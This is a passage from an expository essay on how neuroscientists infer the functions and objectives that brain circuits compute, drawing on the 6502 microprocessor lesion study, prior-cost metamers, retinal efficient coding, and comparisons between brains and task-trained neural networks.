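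$$\frac{dE}{dt} = v - \frac{E}{\tau}$$

Here τ is a time constant, and the stored position fades more slowly if τ is larger. If τ is 20 seconds, an eye that has turned 10 degrees to one side slips back by about half a degree in the first second. The same recordings fit both the description that the cells compute this leaky function correctly and the description that they compute a true integral with a small error. Researchers prefer the second description because they know that an eye should stay where the animal has pointed it, and they did not learn this from the cells.

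Research on navigation relies even more on this way of reasoning. Many animals can find their way home without landmarks by tracking their own movements. Shagrir quotes a 2004 review by Ariane Etienne and Kathryn Jeffery, who describe how signals about a rotating animal's acceleration become signals about its velocity, and then about how far it has turned. They assume that the nervous system integrates twice, although there may be no single circuit that does so.

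### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Many neuroscientists hope that more complete data about the mammalian brain will reveal how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and an Atari games console used an almost identical one. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip's silicon and worked out a full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used the diagram to simulate the chip, which let them record the voltage on every wire and disable any transistor.

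The researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the researchers studied the chip while it started each game. They wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to the account that engineering students learn. In that account, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers using parts such as registers (which store numbers) and adders.

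The lesion study disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped every game. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. The transistors needed for only one game help carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, though someone who knew nothing about computers might mistake some of them for "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

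The other methods produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", arranged in a regular pattern | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to the latest pixel | The five examples have no direct role in setting its brightness |
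| Comparing transistors with one another | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination across the group | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the analysis missed in *Pitfall* |
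| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip processes information |

These methods, applied in the usual way, failed to uncover the functions of a fairly simple machine even with nearly perfect data. Neuroscientists should therefore be cautious when the same methods give similar results in brains.

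Jonas and Kording do not claim that no method could succeed. They blame the approaches that neuroscientists "are currently taking" and suggest better ones, such as controlling which instructions the chip executes during a lesion experiment. They also say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained some. An engineer with the same wiring diagram could trace small groups of transistors until she recognised gates, then adders, then registers. She would succeed partly because she already knew what people build processors to do. She would still have to decide whether a high voltage means 1, which is the problem raised by the argument about gates, and better methods would not remove it.

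A general-purpose processor may be a poor stand-in for a brain. The Apple II used the same chip to run both games and the first popular spreadsheet. The program that makes a game *Donkey Kong* is on the cartridge, so nobody could find it by damaging the processor. Many brain circuits are more specialised. Damage to the visual word form area or its connections disrupts reading in particular, and the loss of a single neuron called H1 can markedly change a fly's behaviour.

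Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. Evolution produced brains, whereas a small team designed the 6502 processor in a few years, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it behaves the same way every time, it has a clearer structure, and they could manipulate any part of it.

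The objection works best against the lesion study, because the three games used mostly the same transistors. It is less convincing against the misleading "tuning" of transistors to brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that these transistors seemed to respond to brightness because both their activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next. A nerve cell's activity can correlate with a feature of the world for a similar reason, however specialised the cell is. Finding a cell that responds to edges therefore does not by itself show that the cell helps to detect them.

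### What experiments on mechanisms can explain

In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021), a philosopher who defends what he calls "ruthless reductionism", discusses much more successful research on mechanisms. He agrees with Marr that the neurophysiologists of Marr's day described behaviour without explaining it, but thinks the criticism is out of date. Neuroscientists can now alter particular molecules in a living animal and see how its behaviour changes, which Bickle thinks explains cognition directly.

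CREB is a protein that helps switch genes on. In 1994, researchers reported that mice with a mutation affecting CREB could learn to fear a place where they had received a shock. The mice still remembered the fear up to an hour later, but their memory was poor the next day. In later experiments, researchers raised the level of CREB in a small fraction of the cells in the amygdala, a region important for fear. These cells were more likely than their neighbours to help store a new fear memory, and killing them after the memory had formed removed it.

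New mechanists also claim this research as a success for their view. They would explain the mouse's memory at several levels, from molecules to synapses to circuits to the whole animal. Bickle thinks that the experiments link molecules to behaviour directly, and that studies of the levels in between are mainly useful for finding such links.

We have learned more from these experiments about how a memory becomes lasting than from any computational theory. But CREB also helps the liver make glucose during a fast, so nobody could tell from the molecule alone that it had anything to do with memory. The researchers knew what the mice had to remember because they had given the shocks themselves. The experiments also don't establish which function memory computes, since two animals could follow different rules about what to retain and for how long, and both could need CREB to do it.

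Marr's defenders can accept Bickle's evidence without accepting his reductionism. *Marr's Attacks* argues that Marr opposed vagueness as well as reductionism, and that facts about neurons and ideas about information processing should constrain each other. Bechtel and Shagrir also hold that neural details constrain which functions and algorithms a brain could use. For example, a nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise an object in a fraction of a second, so they cannot be using an algorithm that needs thousands of cells to respond one after another.

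### Two visual streams and a revised task

Research on a mechanism sometimes changes scientists' minds about its task, as it did with the "what" and "where" pathways of vision. The "what" pathway, or *ventral stream*, runs from the main visual area down into the temporal lobe. The "where" pathway, or *dorsal stream*, runs up into the parietal lobe. Mishkin and his colleagues compared monkeys with damage to one lobe or the other as they chose between two places to look for food. Monkeys with temporal lobe damage had trouble choosing by an object's appearance, and those with parietal lobe damage had trouble choosing the place nearer a landmark.

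Milner and Goodale revised this account after studying a woman known as D.F. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged her ventral stream. She could not describe the angle of a slot in front of her, or hold a card at the same angle. But when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as she reached. Some patients with damage to the parietal lobe can describe the slot's angle but hold their hands at the wrong angle when they reach towards it. Milner and Goodale concluded that the dorsal stream uses vision to control actions, for which it needs an object's size and orientation as well as its location.

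If Milner and Goodale are right, Marr's answer to the question of what vision is for suits the ventral stream better, while the answer from Gibson and the purposive school suits the dorsal stream better. The two streams are not fully separate, however. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that they are connected in several places and that both send signals to the frontal eye fields, which help direct gaze.

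Facts can lead us to revise a goal attribution without entailing the new one, that is, without guaranteeing that it is true. D.F.'s success with the card entails that something in her nervous system used the slot's angle to guide her hand, but not that guiding the hand is what the dorsal stream is for. That conclusion also assumes that her undamaged pathway worked much as it does in healthy people, and that accurate reaching is part of its task rather than a by-product. These are reasonable assumptions, and her case is good evidence. But the dorsal stream had the same anatomy when Mishkin and his colleagues thought it was for locating things.

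Anatomists can also know about connections for decades without knowing what they are for. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, researchers have known since Rafael Lorente de Nó's work in 1938 that the cortex has at least as many connections running backwards, towards earlier stages of processing, as forwards. Marr doubted that expectations had much influence on vision, because we often see things we do not expect. More than half a century passed after Lorente de Nó's work before some neuroscientists proposed that the backward connections carry predictions, and that the brain processes its input further only when a prediction fails. On this account, an important task of the early visual system is to detect surprises.

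## Whether the function computed fixes the objective

Even if neuroscientists agree on exactly which function a brain circuit computes, including which voltages count as the same signal, they still have to find its objective function. As in rational analysis, they usually guess an objective and work out what would serve it best, but they compare the result with recordings from cells. A close match supports the guess without proving it, because the same function can be best for several objectives.

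### A prey detector with three explanations

Imagine a cell in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap whenever it fires. The cell's input is a signal from the eye about the size and speed of a dark spot. Flies tend to produce different signals from falling leaves, and an *evidence ratio* measures how strongly a given signal favours prey:

$$\text{evidence ratio} = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{prey})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no prey})}$$

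A signal that occurs 30% of the time when prey is present and 5% of the time when prey is absent has a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose a cell fires whenever a signal's ratio exceeds 3 and stays silent otherwise. We then know exactly what function the cell computes.

What would make 3 the right threshold? The frog can snap at a leaf, which is a false alarm, or ignore a fly, which is a miss. Firing is the better choice when

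$$P(\text{prey} \mid \text{signal}) \times \text{cost of miss} > P(\text{no prey} \mid \text{signal}) \times \text{cost of false alarm}$$

By Bayes' rule, this is true whenever the evidence ratio exceeds

$$\frac{P(\text{no prey})}{P(\text{prey})} \times \frac{\text{cost of false alarm}}{\text{cost of miss}}$$

The best threshold therefore depends on how common prey is and on how bad each mistake would be:

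| Probability of prey | P(no prey) / P(prey) | Cost of false alarm / cost of miss | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1/3 | 3 |

If prey is present a quarter of the time, a threshold of 3 suits a frog for which the two mistakes are equally bad. If prey is present half the time, the same threshold suits a frog for which a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, perhaps because snapping attracts herons. If prey is rare, it suits a starving frog, for which a miss is worse than a false alarm. All three frogs would snap at the same things. In general, if a false alarm is *c* times as bad as a miss, 3 is the best threshold when the probability of prey is *c*/(*c* + 3). The threshold alone therefore does not determine how often the frog expects prey or how bad each mistake is for it.

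A biologist could count the flies in the pond. If she found that prey was present a quarter of the time, and the threshold was the best one for that pond, the two mistakes would have to be equally harmful to the frog. But she would be assuming that the threshold is best for this pond, and it might instead suit the one where the frog's ancestors lived.

She could also move the frog to a pond where prey is present half the time. The best threshold there would equal the cost ratio, whether that was 1, 3 or 1/3. The frog's new threshold would then reveal that ratio, provided that the frog learned how common prey was in the new pond and the costs stayed the same. If evolution had fixed the threshold, it would stay at 3 in every pond.

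### Prior–cost metamers

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, based an experiment on people on this ambiguity. In colour vision, metamers are lights that look identical but contain different mixtures of wavelengths. Sohn and Jazayeri use the word for different combinations of a prior (how often each situation occurs) and a cost function that make the same behaviour optimal, like the three rows of the frog's table.

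One study was designed to test two views of how people make decisions under uncertainty. According to Bayesian decision theory, people learn how often things happen and how serious each mistake is, and combine the two. The alternative is that people learn what works by trial and error, without a separate internal model of either.

Sohn and Jazayeri switched people from one prior–cost pair to a metamer of it and tested whether their behaviour changed. Someone who has learned only what to do already behaves in the best way for the new pair, so she has no reason to change. But someone with separate models of the prior and the cost has to update both, and may go wrong until she has finished. If the frog had separate models and moved from the first row of the table to the second, its threshold would fall to 1 if it updated the probability first or rise to 9 if it updated the cost first, then return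 to 3 once it had updated both.

One of Sohn and Jazayeri's two experiments tested timing. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* describes a typical timing task, in which two flashes mark an interval of 600 to 1,000 milliseconds and the participant tries to reproduce it by pressing a key. Someone who tends to press late might expect long intervals, or might have learned that pressing early is the worse mistake. The other experiment used a visuomotor rotation task, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand's movement and people have to compensate. Researchers had traditionally explained behaviour in both tasks with Bayesian theory, but Sohn and Jazayeri's results supported that explanation only for timing.

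Earlier researchers also tried to separate beliefs from costs. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) varied both the distribution of intervals and the way errors affected people's performance scores. In *Observing the Observer (I)*, Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010) proposed a statistical method that fits one model to what a person believes and another to how her preferences turn beliefs into responses. The method assumes that people update their beliefs to optimise their behaviour. The metamer experiment is useful because it tests whether someone has separate beliefs and costs at all.

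The timing result is encouraging for anyone who wants to infer objectives, since it suggests that people sometimes represent costs separately and that a good experiment can detect this. The result for visuomotor rotation is a warning that a prior and a cost function fitted to a person's movements might not correspond to anything in her brain. Sohn and Jazayeri could also set the priors and costs themselves, an advantage that researchers studying evolution lack.

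### Edges, predictions and redundancy in the retina

Many retinal ganglion cells respond to light in a *centre-surround* pattern. Light in a small central patch excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. Marr described this pattern with the filter ∇²*G* ∗ *I*, which he explained as a step towards finding edges.

*Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations* (Młynarski, 2025) reviews derivations of much the same pattern from other objectives. In 1982, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs explained it as *predictive coding*, in which a cell signals only the difference between the light at its centre and the level predicted from the surrounding light. In 1990, Atick and Redlich derived it from the goal of removing redundancy, or information that neighbouring cells would otherwise repeat.

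A simple centre-surround filter subtracts the average of each brightness value's two neighbours from that value. If the row 50, 50, 50, 80, 80, 80 continues unchanged at both ends, the output is 0, 0, −15, 15, 0, 0. For Marr, the change of sign marks an edge. On the predictive account, the neighbours' average is a prediction and the output is its error. The filter also removes redundancy, because most values repeat their neighbours and the output is zero wherever they do. The output would be the same whichever of these jobs the filter was for.

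Researchers can try to choose between these explanations by examining how the filter changes with brightness. Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments, so the number a photoreceptor catches typically varies by about 100, or 1%, when the average is 10,000, and by about 10, or 10%, when the average is 100. A few neighbours therefore give a poor prediction in dim light, so a predictive cell should average over a wider area.

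Młynarski describes a 2023 study by Gupta, himself and others, who recorded from thousands of ganglion cells in mice. Cells that view the lower part of the scene, where the light is dimmer, had broad, shallow surrounds, while cells that view the upper part had sharp ones. The surrounds changed smoothly across the retina, with a rapid transition at the horizon.

As Park and Pillow (2026) explain in *Bayesian efficient coding*, Atick and Redlich predicted that a cell whose objective is to transmit as much information as possible should subtract its surround in bright light but only average its inputs in dim light. Measurements from the retina are consistent with this prediction.

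The wider surrounds are weak evidence against edge detection, because an engineer looking for edges in a noisy picture would also blur it more. Marr would have more trouble explaining why a cell would stop subtracting its surround. Averaging each value in the row with its two neighbours gives 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, with no change of sign at the edge. A defender of Marr could reply that the cortex finds the edge later, but then the need to find edges no longer explains why the retina filters the image as it does.

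Changes with light level are therefore better evidence for efficient transmission than for edge detection. They are less useful for distinguishing predictive coding from redundancy removal, because the two are closely related and lead to similar filters.

Ganglion cells may also have more than one objective. Researchers have sorted them into about thirty types by their responses. One recently discovered type signals a change from mostly green to mostly ultraviolet surroundings, which may happen when an animal raises its head from the ground towards the sky. Some cells fire when an expected flash does not appear. Each type could have its own objective, but Młynarski also describes models in which all the cells share the objective of transmitting information and divide the work between them. When the modellers added more cells, new types emerged. Whether cells compute the same function may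 therefore not determine whether they share an objective.

Młynarski calls it a "hard inverse problem" to infer which selection pressures acted on a system when we can observe only its current state. He still thinks a close match between theory and recordings can be evidence that evolution and development guided the system towards the proposed objective.

### The loss that best fits a blowfly's eye

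Efficient transmission is itself an ambiguous objective. Park and Pillow point out that the best code depends on how often each stimulus occurs, how cells turn stimuli into responses, what limits their resources, and which loss function scores the uncertainty that remains after the brain has received the response.

They compare three codes for a stimulus with two dimensions, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a target. The uncertainty (standard deviation) in each dimension is 10 units to begin with. Each code reduces it by different amounts, and lower scores are better:

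| Uncertainty remaining in each dimension | Product | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | **10** | 11 | 101 |
| 2 and 7 | 14 | **9** | 53 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 | **50** |

The code that leaves uncertainties of 1 and 10 transmits the most information, because information depends on the product of the two uncertainties, but it reveals nothing about one of the dimensions. Leaving 2 and 7 is best for minimizing the average size of errors, and leaving 5 and 5 is best if large errors are especially harmful. Park and Pillow conclude that which code is optimal depends on the loss function.

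Park and Pillow also imagine two students taking an exam with four options per question. One can always rule out two options but has to guess between the other two. She has 1 bit of information per question and scores 50% on average. The second student picks the right answer 80% of the time and spreads her doubt evenly over the other three options, which gives her only 0.96 bits. Neuroscientists often say that, when we don't know the brain's true loss function, it is best to assume that the brain maximises information. Park and Pillow find no justification for this.

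The choice of loss also affects predictions about the retina. In bright light, a code that maximises information makes the responses of different cells uncorrelated. In Park and Pillow's model, codes that penalise large errors more heavily leave more correlation between cells, even when there is almost no noise. The amount of correlation in bright light could therefore be evidence about the loss function, if researchers also measured the noise and the limits on the cells' resources.

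Park and Pillow used their framework to reinterpret a 1981 study by Simon Laughlin. Laughlin recorded from large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the photoreceptors in a blowfly's eye, and compared their responses with the contrasts he had measured in natural scenes. A cell with a limited number of response levels transmits the most information if it uses each level equally often, so it should distinguish more finely between common contrasts than rare ones. The cells' responses were close to this prediction, and many neuroscientists regard the study as the first experimental confirmation of efficient coding.

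Park and Pillow tried loss functions of the form

$$\text{loss} = |\text{error}|^p$$

A larger *p* penalises large errors more heavily, and as *p* approaches zero, the best code approaches the one that maximises information. By a standard result in signal compression, a cell with many response levels should allot them to contrasts in proportion to

$$P(\text{contrast})^{1/(1+p)}$$

Suppose small contrasts are eight times as common as large ones. To maximise information, the cell should distinguish eight times as finely between small contrasts as between large ones. The best ratio is only 4 if *p* is 1/2, and 2 if *p* is 2, because the cell then needs to keep more precision for large contrasts.

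Setting *p* = 1/2 fitted Laughlin's data best. The typical discrepancy across his ten data points was 0.015, compared with 0.051 under maximum information, on a scale where the full response is 1. The fit to the data also implies that the cell uses intermediate response levels more often than extreme ones, as the loss with *p* = 1/2 predicts, whereas maximising information would make it use every level equally.

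This is a real improvement in fit, but 1/2 was the smallest positive exponent Park and Pillow tested, so a smaller one might fit even better. The result also depends on how common each contrast is. If small contrasts are eight times as common as large ones, the best response curve for *p* = 1/2 is the same curve that would maximise information if they were only four times as common. So if blowflies see more large contrasts than Laughlin's sample contained, the old interpretation could still be right. Park and Pillow add that measuring contrast on another scale would have changed their results.

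The exponent of 1/2 has independent support. Schaffner and colleagues arrived at the same value, without assuming anything about maximising information, by working out which code would earn an animal the most reward in repeated choices between two options. But they assumed that reward rises in proportion to the stimulus, and it isn't obvious why this should be true of contrast for a blowfly.

Park and Pillow are more cautious about H1, the blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion. When they assumed a normal distribution of motions, as in the laboratory recording, a loss function with an exponent of 5.75 fitted best. When they assumed that extreme motions were more common, as they may be when a fly turns abruptly in flight, an exponent of 8.5 fitted best and matched the response curve more closely. But the probabilities that the two models predicted for each response differed by at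 most 0.008. Park and Pillow do not treat either exponent as an estimate of the cell's true loss function.

They acknowledge that several combinations of constraints and losses may make the same code optimal. They suggest narrowing the possibilities by measuring the stimuli, the noise, the brain's use of resources and how different errors affect behaviour.

### Methods that start from the data

Some researchers try to infer an objective from data rather than test one they have guessed. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) review ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's loss functions, which they place at Marr's computational level.

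The most direct approach is to offer people choices. *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control* (Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2004) took its method from economics. If someone likes three apples and three oranges as much as ten apples and one orange, economists say she is *indifferent* between them, and they can draw a curve through all the combinations she likes equally well. Körding and colleagues drew such curves for physical effort.

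Five volunteers each held the handle of a robot arm that pushed against the hand in pulses of varying strength and duration. On each trial, a volunteer felt two pulses and chose one to feel again. The researchers had asked the volunteers to choose the pulse that required less effort. It took 40 trials to find each pair of pulses between which a volunteer was indifferent.

If people minimised force multiplied by duration, they would accept a pulse that lasted twice as long only if it was half as strong. They might instead minimise the square of the force multiplied by duration, or just the peak force. The results did not fit any simple formula. For pulses shorter than about 150 milliseconds, a longer pulse had to be weaker to seem equally good. But above about half a second, a longer pulse could be stronger, and people preferred a two-second pulse to a one-second pulse of the same strength.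 Körding and colleagues explain that the longer pulses also built up more slowly, so people had time to adjust. The curves were very similar across all five volunteers.

Indifference curves show which efforts people prefer, but not by how much. People would make the same choice between two pulses whether their unpleasantness was 1 and 2 or 1 and 100. To measure unpleasantness, the researchers looked for a smaller pulse that was as unpleasant twice in a row as a larger one was once, and assumed that two pulses were exactly twice as unpleasant as one. This assumption is reasonable, but if the second pulse was worse because the arm was already tired, the numbers would be wrong.

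The experiment revealed what counts as effort for a person who is trying to minimise it. It could not show that minimising effort is the motor system's purpose, because the researchers had given the volunteers that goal. Such measurements are still better than assuming a convenient formula. In another 2004 study, Körding and Wolpert inferred that the cost of missing a target rises with the square of the error when errors are small, but less steeply when they are large. Modellers often assume that it rises with the square for errors of every size. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) found that people's effort costs are also more complicated than a simple square.

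Nobody can ask a group of neurons which of two pulses took less effort. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way of inferring rewards from behaviour alone. For example, someone who sees a mouse run to the same corner of a maze every day might infer that there is food there. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, apply this method to neurons, treating each one as an agent whose only choice is whether to fire. They assume that the whole network maximises

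$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \times \text{information cost}$$

The reward depends on the state of the network and its input. The information cost measures how much each neuron's firing depends on the input and on the other neurons, and λ sets its weight.

Chalk and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks whose rewards they had chosen. One network of eight neurons received a reward if exactly two neurons fired in response to one input, or exactly six in response to another. This rule was difficult to guess from the neurons' responses, but with enough data the method recovered the rewarded numbers. The researchers could then predict how the other neurons should respond if one died. In another simulation, seven neurons received an image of seven pixels, and the method revealed that the network encoded whether more than three pixels were on.

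These networks were tiny, and each additional neuron doubles the number of possible states, so eight neurons have 256 states and 30 have more than a billion. For larger networks, the researchers have to make assumptions about the form of the reward. They tried three on a ring of 12 neurons: that only a few states earn a reward, that the reward depends on pairs of neurons, and that it depends only on how many neurons are active. All three gave a reasonable approximation of the true reward. But when the researchers made information more costly, the model based only on the number of active neurons failed to predict the new responses.

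For a network with no external input, Chalk and colleagues derived an explicit formula for the reward. Leaving aside its scale and a constant, it is

$$r(\sigma) = \sum_i \log \frac{p(\sigma_i \mid \text{other neurons})}{p(\sigma_i)}$$

Here σ is the state of the whole network, and σ*ᵢ* is the state of neuron *i*, firing or not. Suppose that two neurons each fire half the time and their states match 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 2 log(0.9/0.5), or about 1.2, when they match, and 2 log(0.1/0.5), or about −3.2, when they don't. So the formula implies that matching is rewarded. But it would give the same result if an accident of development had connected the two neurons for no purpose.

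The formula needs only the probabilities of the different states. It would even give a reward function for the atoms in a magnet, which physicists describe with the same type of model that Chalk and colleagues used for their ring of neurons. A reward function inferred in this way is therefore not evidence that a system has an objective.

Chalk and colleagues have a better test. A network with an objective should adapt when conditions change so that it continues to achieve that objective. In a magnet, if someone removes some of the interactions between atoms, the rest do not change to compensate. Successful predictions about how a real network adapts would be good evidence for the inferred reward, although Chalk and colleagues tested only simulations. Failed predictions would be harder to interpret, because a circuit with a fixed threshold, like the prey detector, might serve a purpose without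 adapting. The researchers acknowledge that real networks may adapt only partly, and that the method can mislead if a network is only approximately optimal.

Tkačik also helped to develop a method for systems that fall short of the optimum. In *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021) express a theory of optimality as a Bayesian prior. If θ stands for a circuit's properties, such as the strengths of its connections, and *U*(θ) for how well those properties serve a proposed objective, then

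$$P(\theta) \propto e^{\beta U(\theta)}$$

When β is zero, every version of the circuit is equally likely before researchers look at the data, and as β increases, versions that serve the objective better become more likely. If one version scores 1 and another scores 0, a β of 2 makes the better one about 7.4 times as likely. The researchers rely less on the theory as they get more data. They can also estimate from the data how close the circuit comes to the proposed optimum. Młynarski and colleagues demonstrated the approach on recordings from the visual cortex.

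This answers part of Kitcher's worry about assuming that brains are optimal, because researchers can measure how close to optimal a brain is. But they still have to supply the objective, *U*. If edge detection and predictive coding favour nearly the same filter, recordings of that filter will support both objectives about equally.

### Thermostats, songbirds and set points

A thermostat's mechanism seems to fix its objective. When the dial is at 20 °C, the thermostat compares the room's temperature with 20 °C and turns on the heating if the room is colder. An engineer who had never seen a thermostat could find this target, or *set point*, by warming and cooling the room. She could also open the case and find the part that stores it.

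A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor, often his father, and practises for weeks until his own song resembles it. A finch that loses his hearing before he starts to practise never develops a normal song, which suggests that he needs to compare his own voice with the memory.

In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing finches. They sometimes played a sound that made the bird hear a distorted syllable. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more when an expected distortion did not occur. In 2019, Todd Roberts and colleagues used light to activate a pathway in the brains of young finches, and found that longer or shorter pulses led the birds to learn longer or shorter syllables. The pulses had apparently implanted part of the memory that a bird tries to match.

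The finch is the best evidence that a mechanism can reveal an objective. His stored memory, hearing and error signals involve different cells or connections, so researchers can alter one and see what happens to the others. The prey detector's threshold, by contrast, combines a belief and a cost in a single number.

A thermostat shows why this separation matters. A thermostat set to 22 °C whose sensor reads two degrees too high will keep a room at 20 °C, just like an accurate one set to 20 °C. Someone who only watched the room could not tell the two apart, but an engineer could by removing and testing each sensor.

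The finch's brain seems to store the remembered song as a target, so it is reasonable to say that matching this song is an objective of his song circuits, and that we know this mainly from studying the mechanism. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when someone pushes it, but nobody thinks the marble has a goal, and no part of the marble or the bowl stores a target and compares the marble's position with it.

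A set point is still not quite a purpose. A thermostat that keeps a cabinet at 37 °C could be for hatching eggs or for growing bacteria. If someone puts hen's eggs in the cabinet and turns the dial down to 30 °C by mistake, the thermostat will hold the cabinet at 30 °C perfectly while the eggs fail to hatch. Nothing inside the thermostat shows that the set point is wrong, and we know it is wrong because we know the cabinet is for hatching eggs.

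A set point in the brain can be wrong in the same way. A male zebra finch raised with Bengalese finches will copy their song. He may match his memory of that song almost perfectly and still sing one that is less attractive to females of his own species. If song learning evolved because it helped males find mates, his circuits have reached their set point but may fail to perform their selected-effect function.

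People have a biological thermostat too. During a fever, the brain raises its target for the body's temperature, so someone whose target has risen to 39 °C may shiver at 37 °C. A physiologist could find the new target by observing at what temperatures the patient shivers and sweats. But to learn whether fever is for fighting infection, the physiologist would need to know whether patients or animals with a fever recover better than those without one, and whether that advantage is why fever evolved.

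## Neural networks trained on tasks as evidence of the brain's objectives

To explain stereo vision, Marr had to work out what a good solution would look like and then show that it would succeed. Neuroscientists can now leave much of this work to a computer. They choose a task, train an artificial neural network until it performs the task well, and compare the internal activity of this *task-trained network* with recordings from a brain. If the two are alike, the researchers infer that a similar objective shaped the brain.

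An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to reduce a loss function, such as a penalty for naming the wrong object in a photograph. In terms of the conditional behind Marr's theories, the loss function represents the task *T*, the training images represent the world *W*, and the trained network computes *f*. The researcher still has to choose *T*, but she can train several networks on different tasks and see which is most like the brain, which seems to let her discover *T* instead of assuming it.

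### From a photograph to a score

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues used this method to study the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region near the end of the ventral stream. They had recordings from 168 IT sites in macaques that had looked at 5,760 pictures of objects such as cars, faces and fruit. They also had networks optimised to recognise objects in other pictures. The top layer of their best network predicted about half of the variation in IT responses that any model could have predicted, although nobody had trained it on brain recordings. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, told The Transmitter that this kind of similarity "so did not have to be", because one system is a computer program and the other is biological.

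A typical comparison goes like this:

1. The researchers show the same images to the animal and the network. They record each neuron's response and the activity of every unit in one of the network's layers.
2. Using some of the images, they fit a regression that predicts a neuron's response *y* from the activities *x* of the network's units:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

3. They use the fitted weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

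The last step needs new images because a layer can have more units than there are images. With that many weights, a regression can reproduce almost any responses used to fit it. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a version that averages each neuron's response from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears. A region's score is the median correlation across its neurons.

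A correlation of 0.6 means that the predictions account for 36% (0.6²) of the variation in a neuron's responses. But neurons respond differently to the same picture on different occasions. If repeated showings imply that even a perfect model would reach only 0.8, researchers may divide 0.6 by 0.8 and report a score of 0.75. Brain-Score, a public platform, combines many such results with comparisons of behaviour. Its 2021–22 competition used 33 benchmarks, according to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022).

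A network can get a high score even if none of its units behaves like the neuron. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is three times an object's width *w* plus its height *h*. One network has a unit for *w* and a unit for *h*, and another has a unit for *w* + *h* and a unit for *w* − *h*. The regression gives the first network's units weights of 3 and 1, and the second's weights of 2 and 1, because 2(*w* + *h*) + (*w* − *h*) = 3*w* + *h*. Both networks get a perfect score, although their units respond to different things.

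### The argument from optimised features

In 2019, Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap, Konrad Kording and many colleagues proposed that neuroscientists try to explain brains as people explain artificial networks. It is hard to say what each unit in a large network does, but we can briefly state the network's objective function, how its weights change during training, and how its units are connected. Richards and colleagues suggested looking for the same three things in brains. They did not expect a single objective for the whole brain. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had already proposed that different regions optimise different cost functions, and that these functions change as a person develops.

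In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) present the method as a way to ask why brains work as they do, which they think neuroscientists ask less often than how they work. If networks optimised for a task have the same peculiarities as people, the task may explain those peculiarities.

People find pictures harder to recognise upside down, and the effect is larger for faces than for most other objects. In 2023, Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise faces show the same effect, while networks trained to recognise objects do not. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars, and one trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright faces. The effect therefore seems to come from learning to distinguish similar things that usually appear the same way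 up. This is much better evidence than a single high score, because the researchers changed the task and the training images and saw the effect change with them.

Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) note in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* that physiologists can measure thousands of features of a visual circuit, many of which may not matter for a given purpose. For example, photoreceptors inhibit their neighbours, which may or may not help an animal judge how fast things are moving. If a model optimised to estimate motion develops the same feature, they think this is a compelling reason to believe that the feature contributes to performance.

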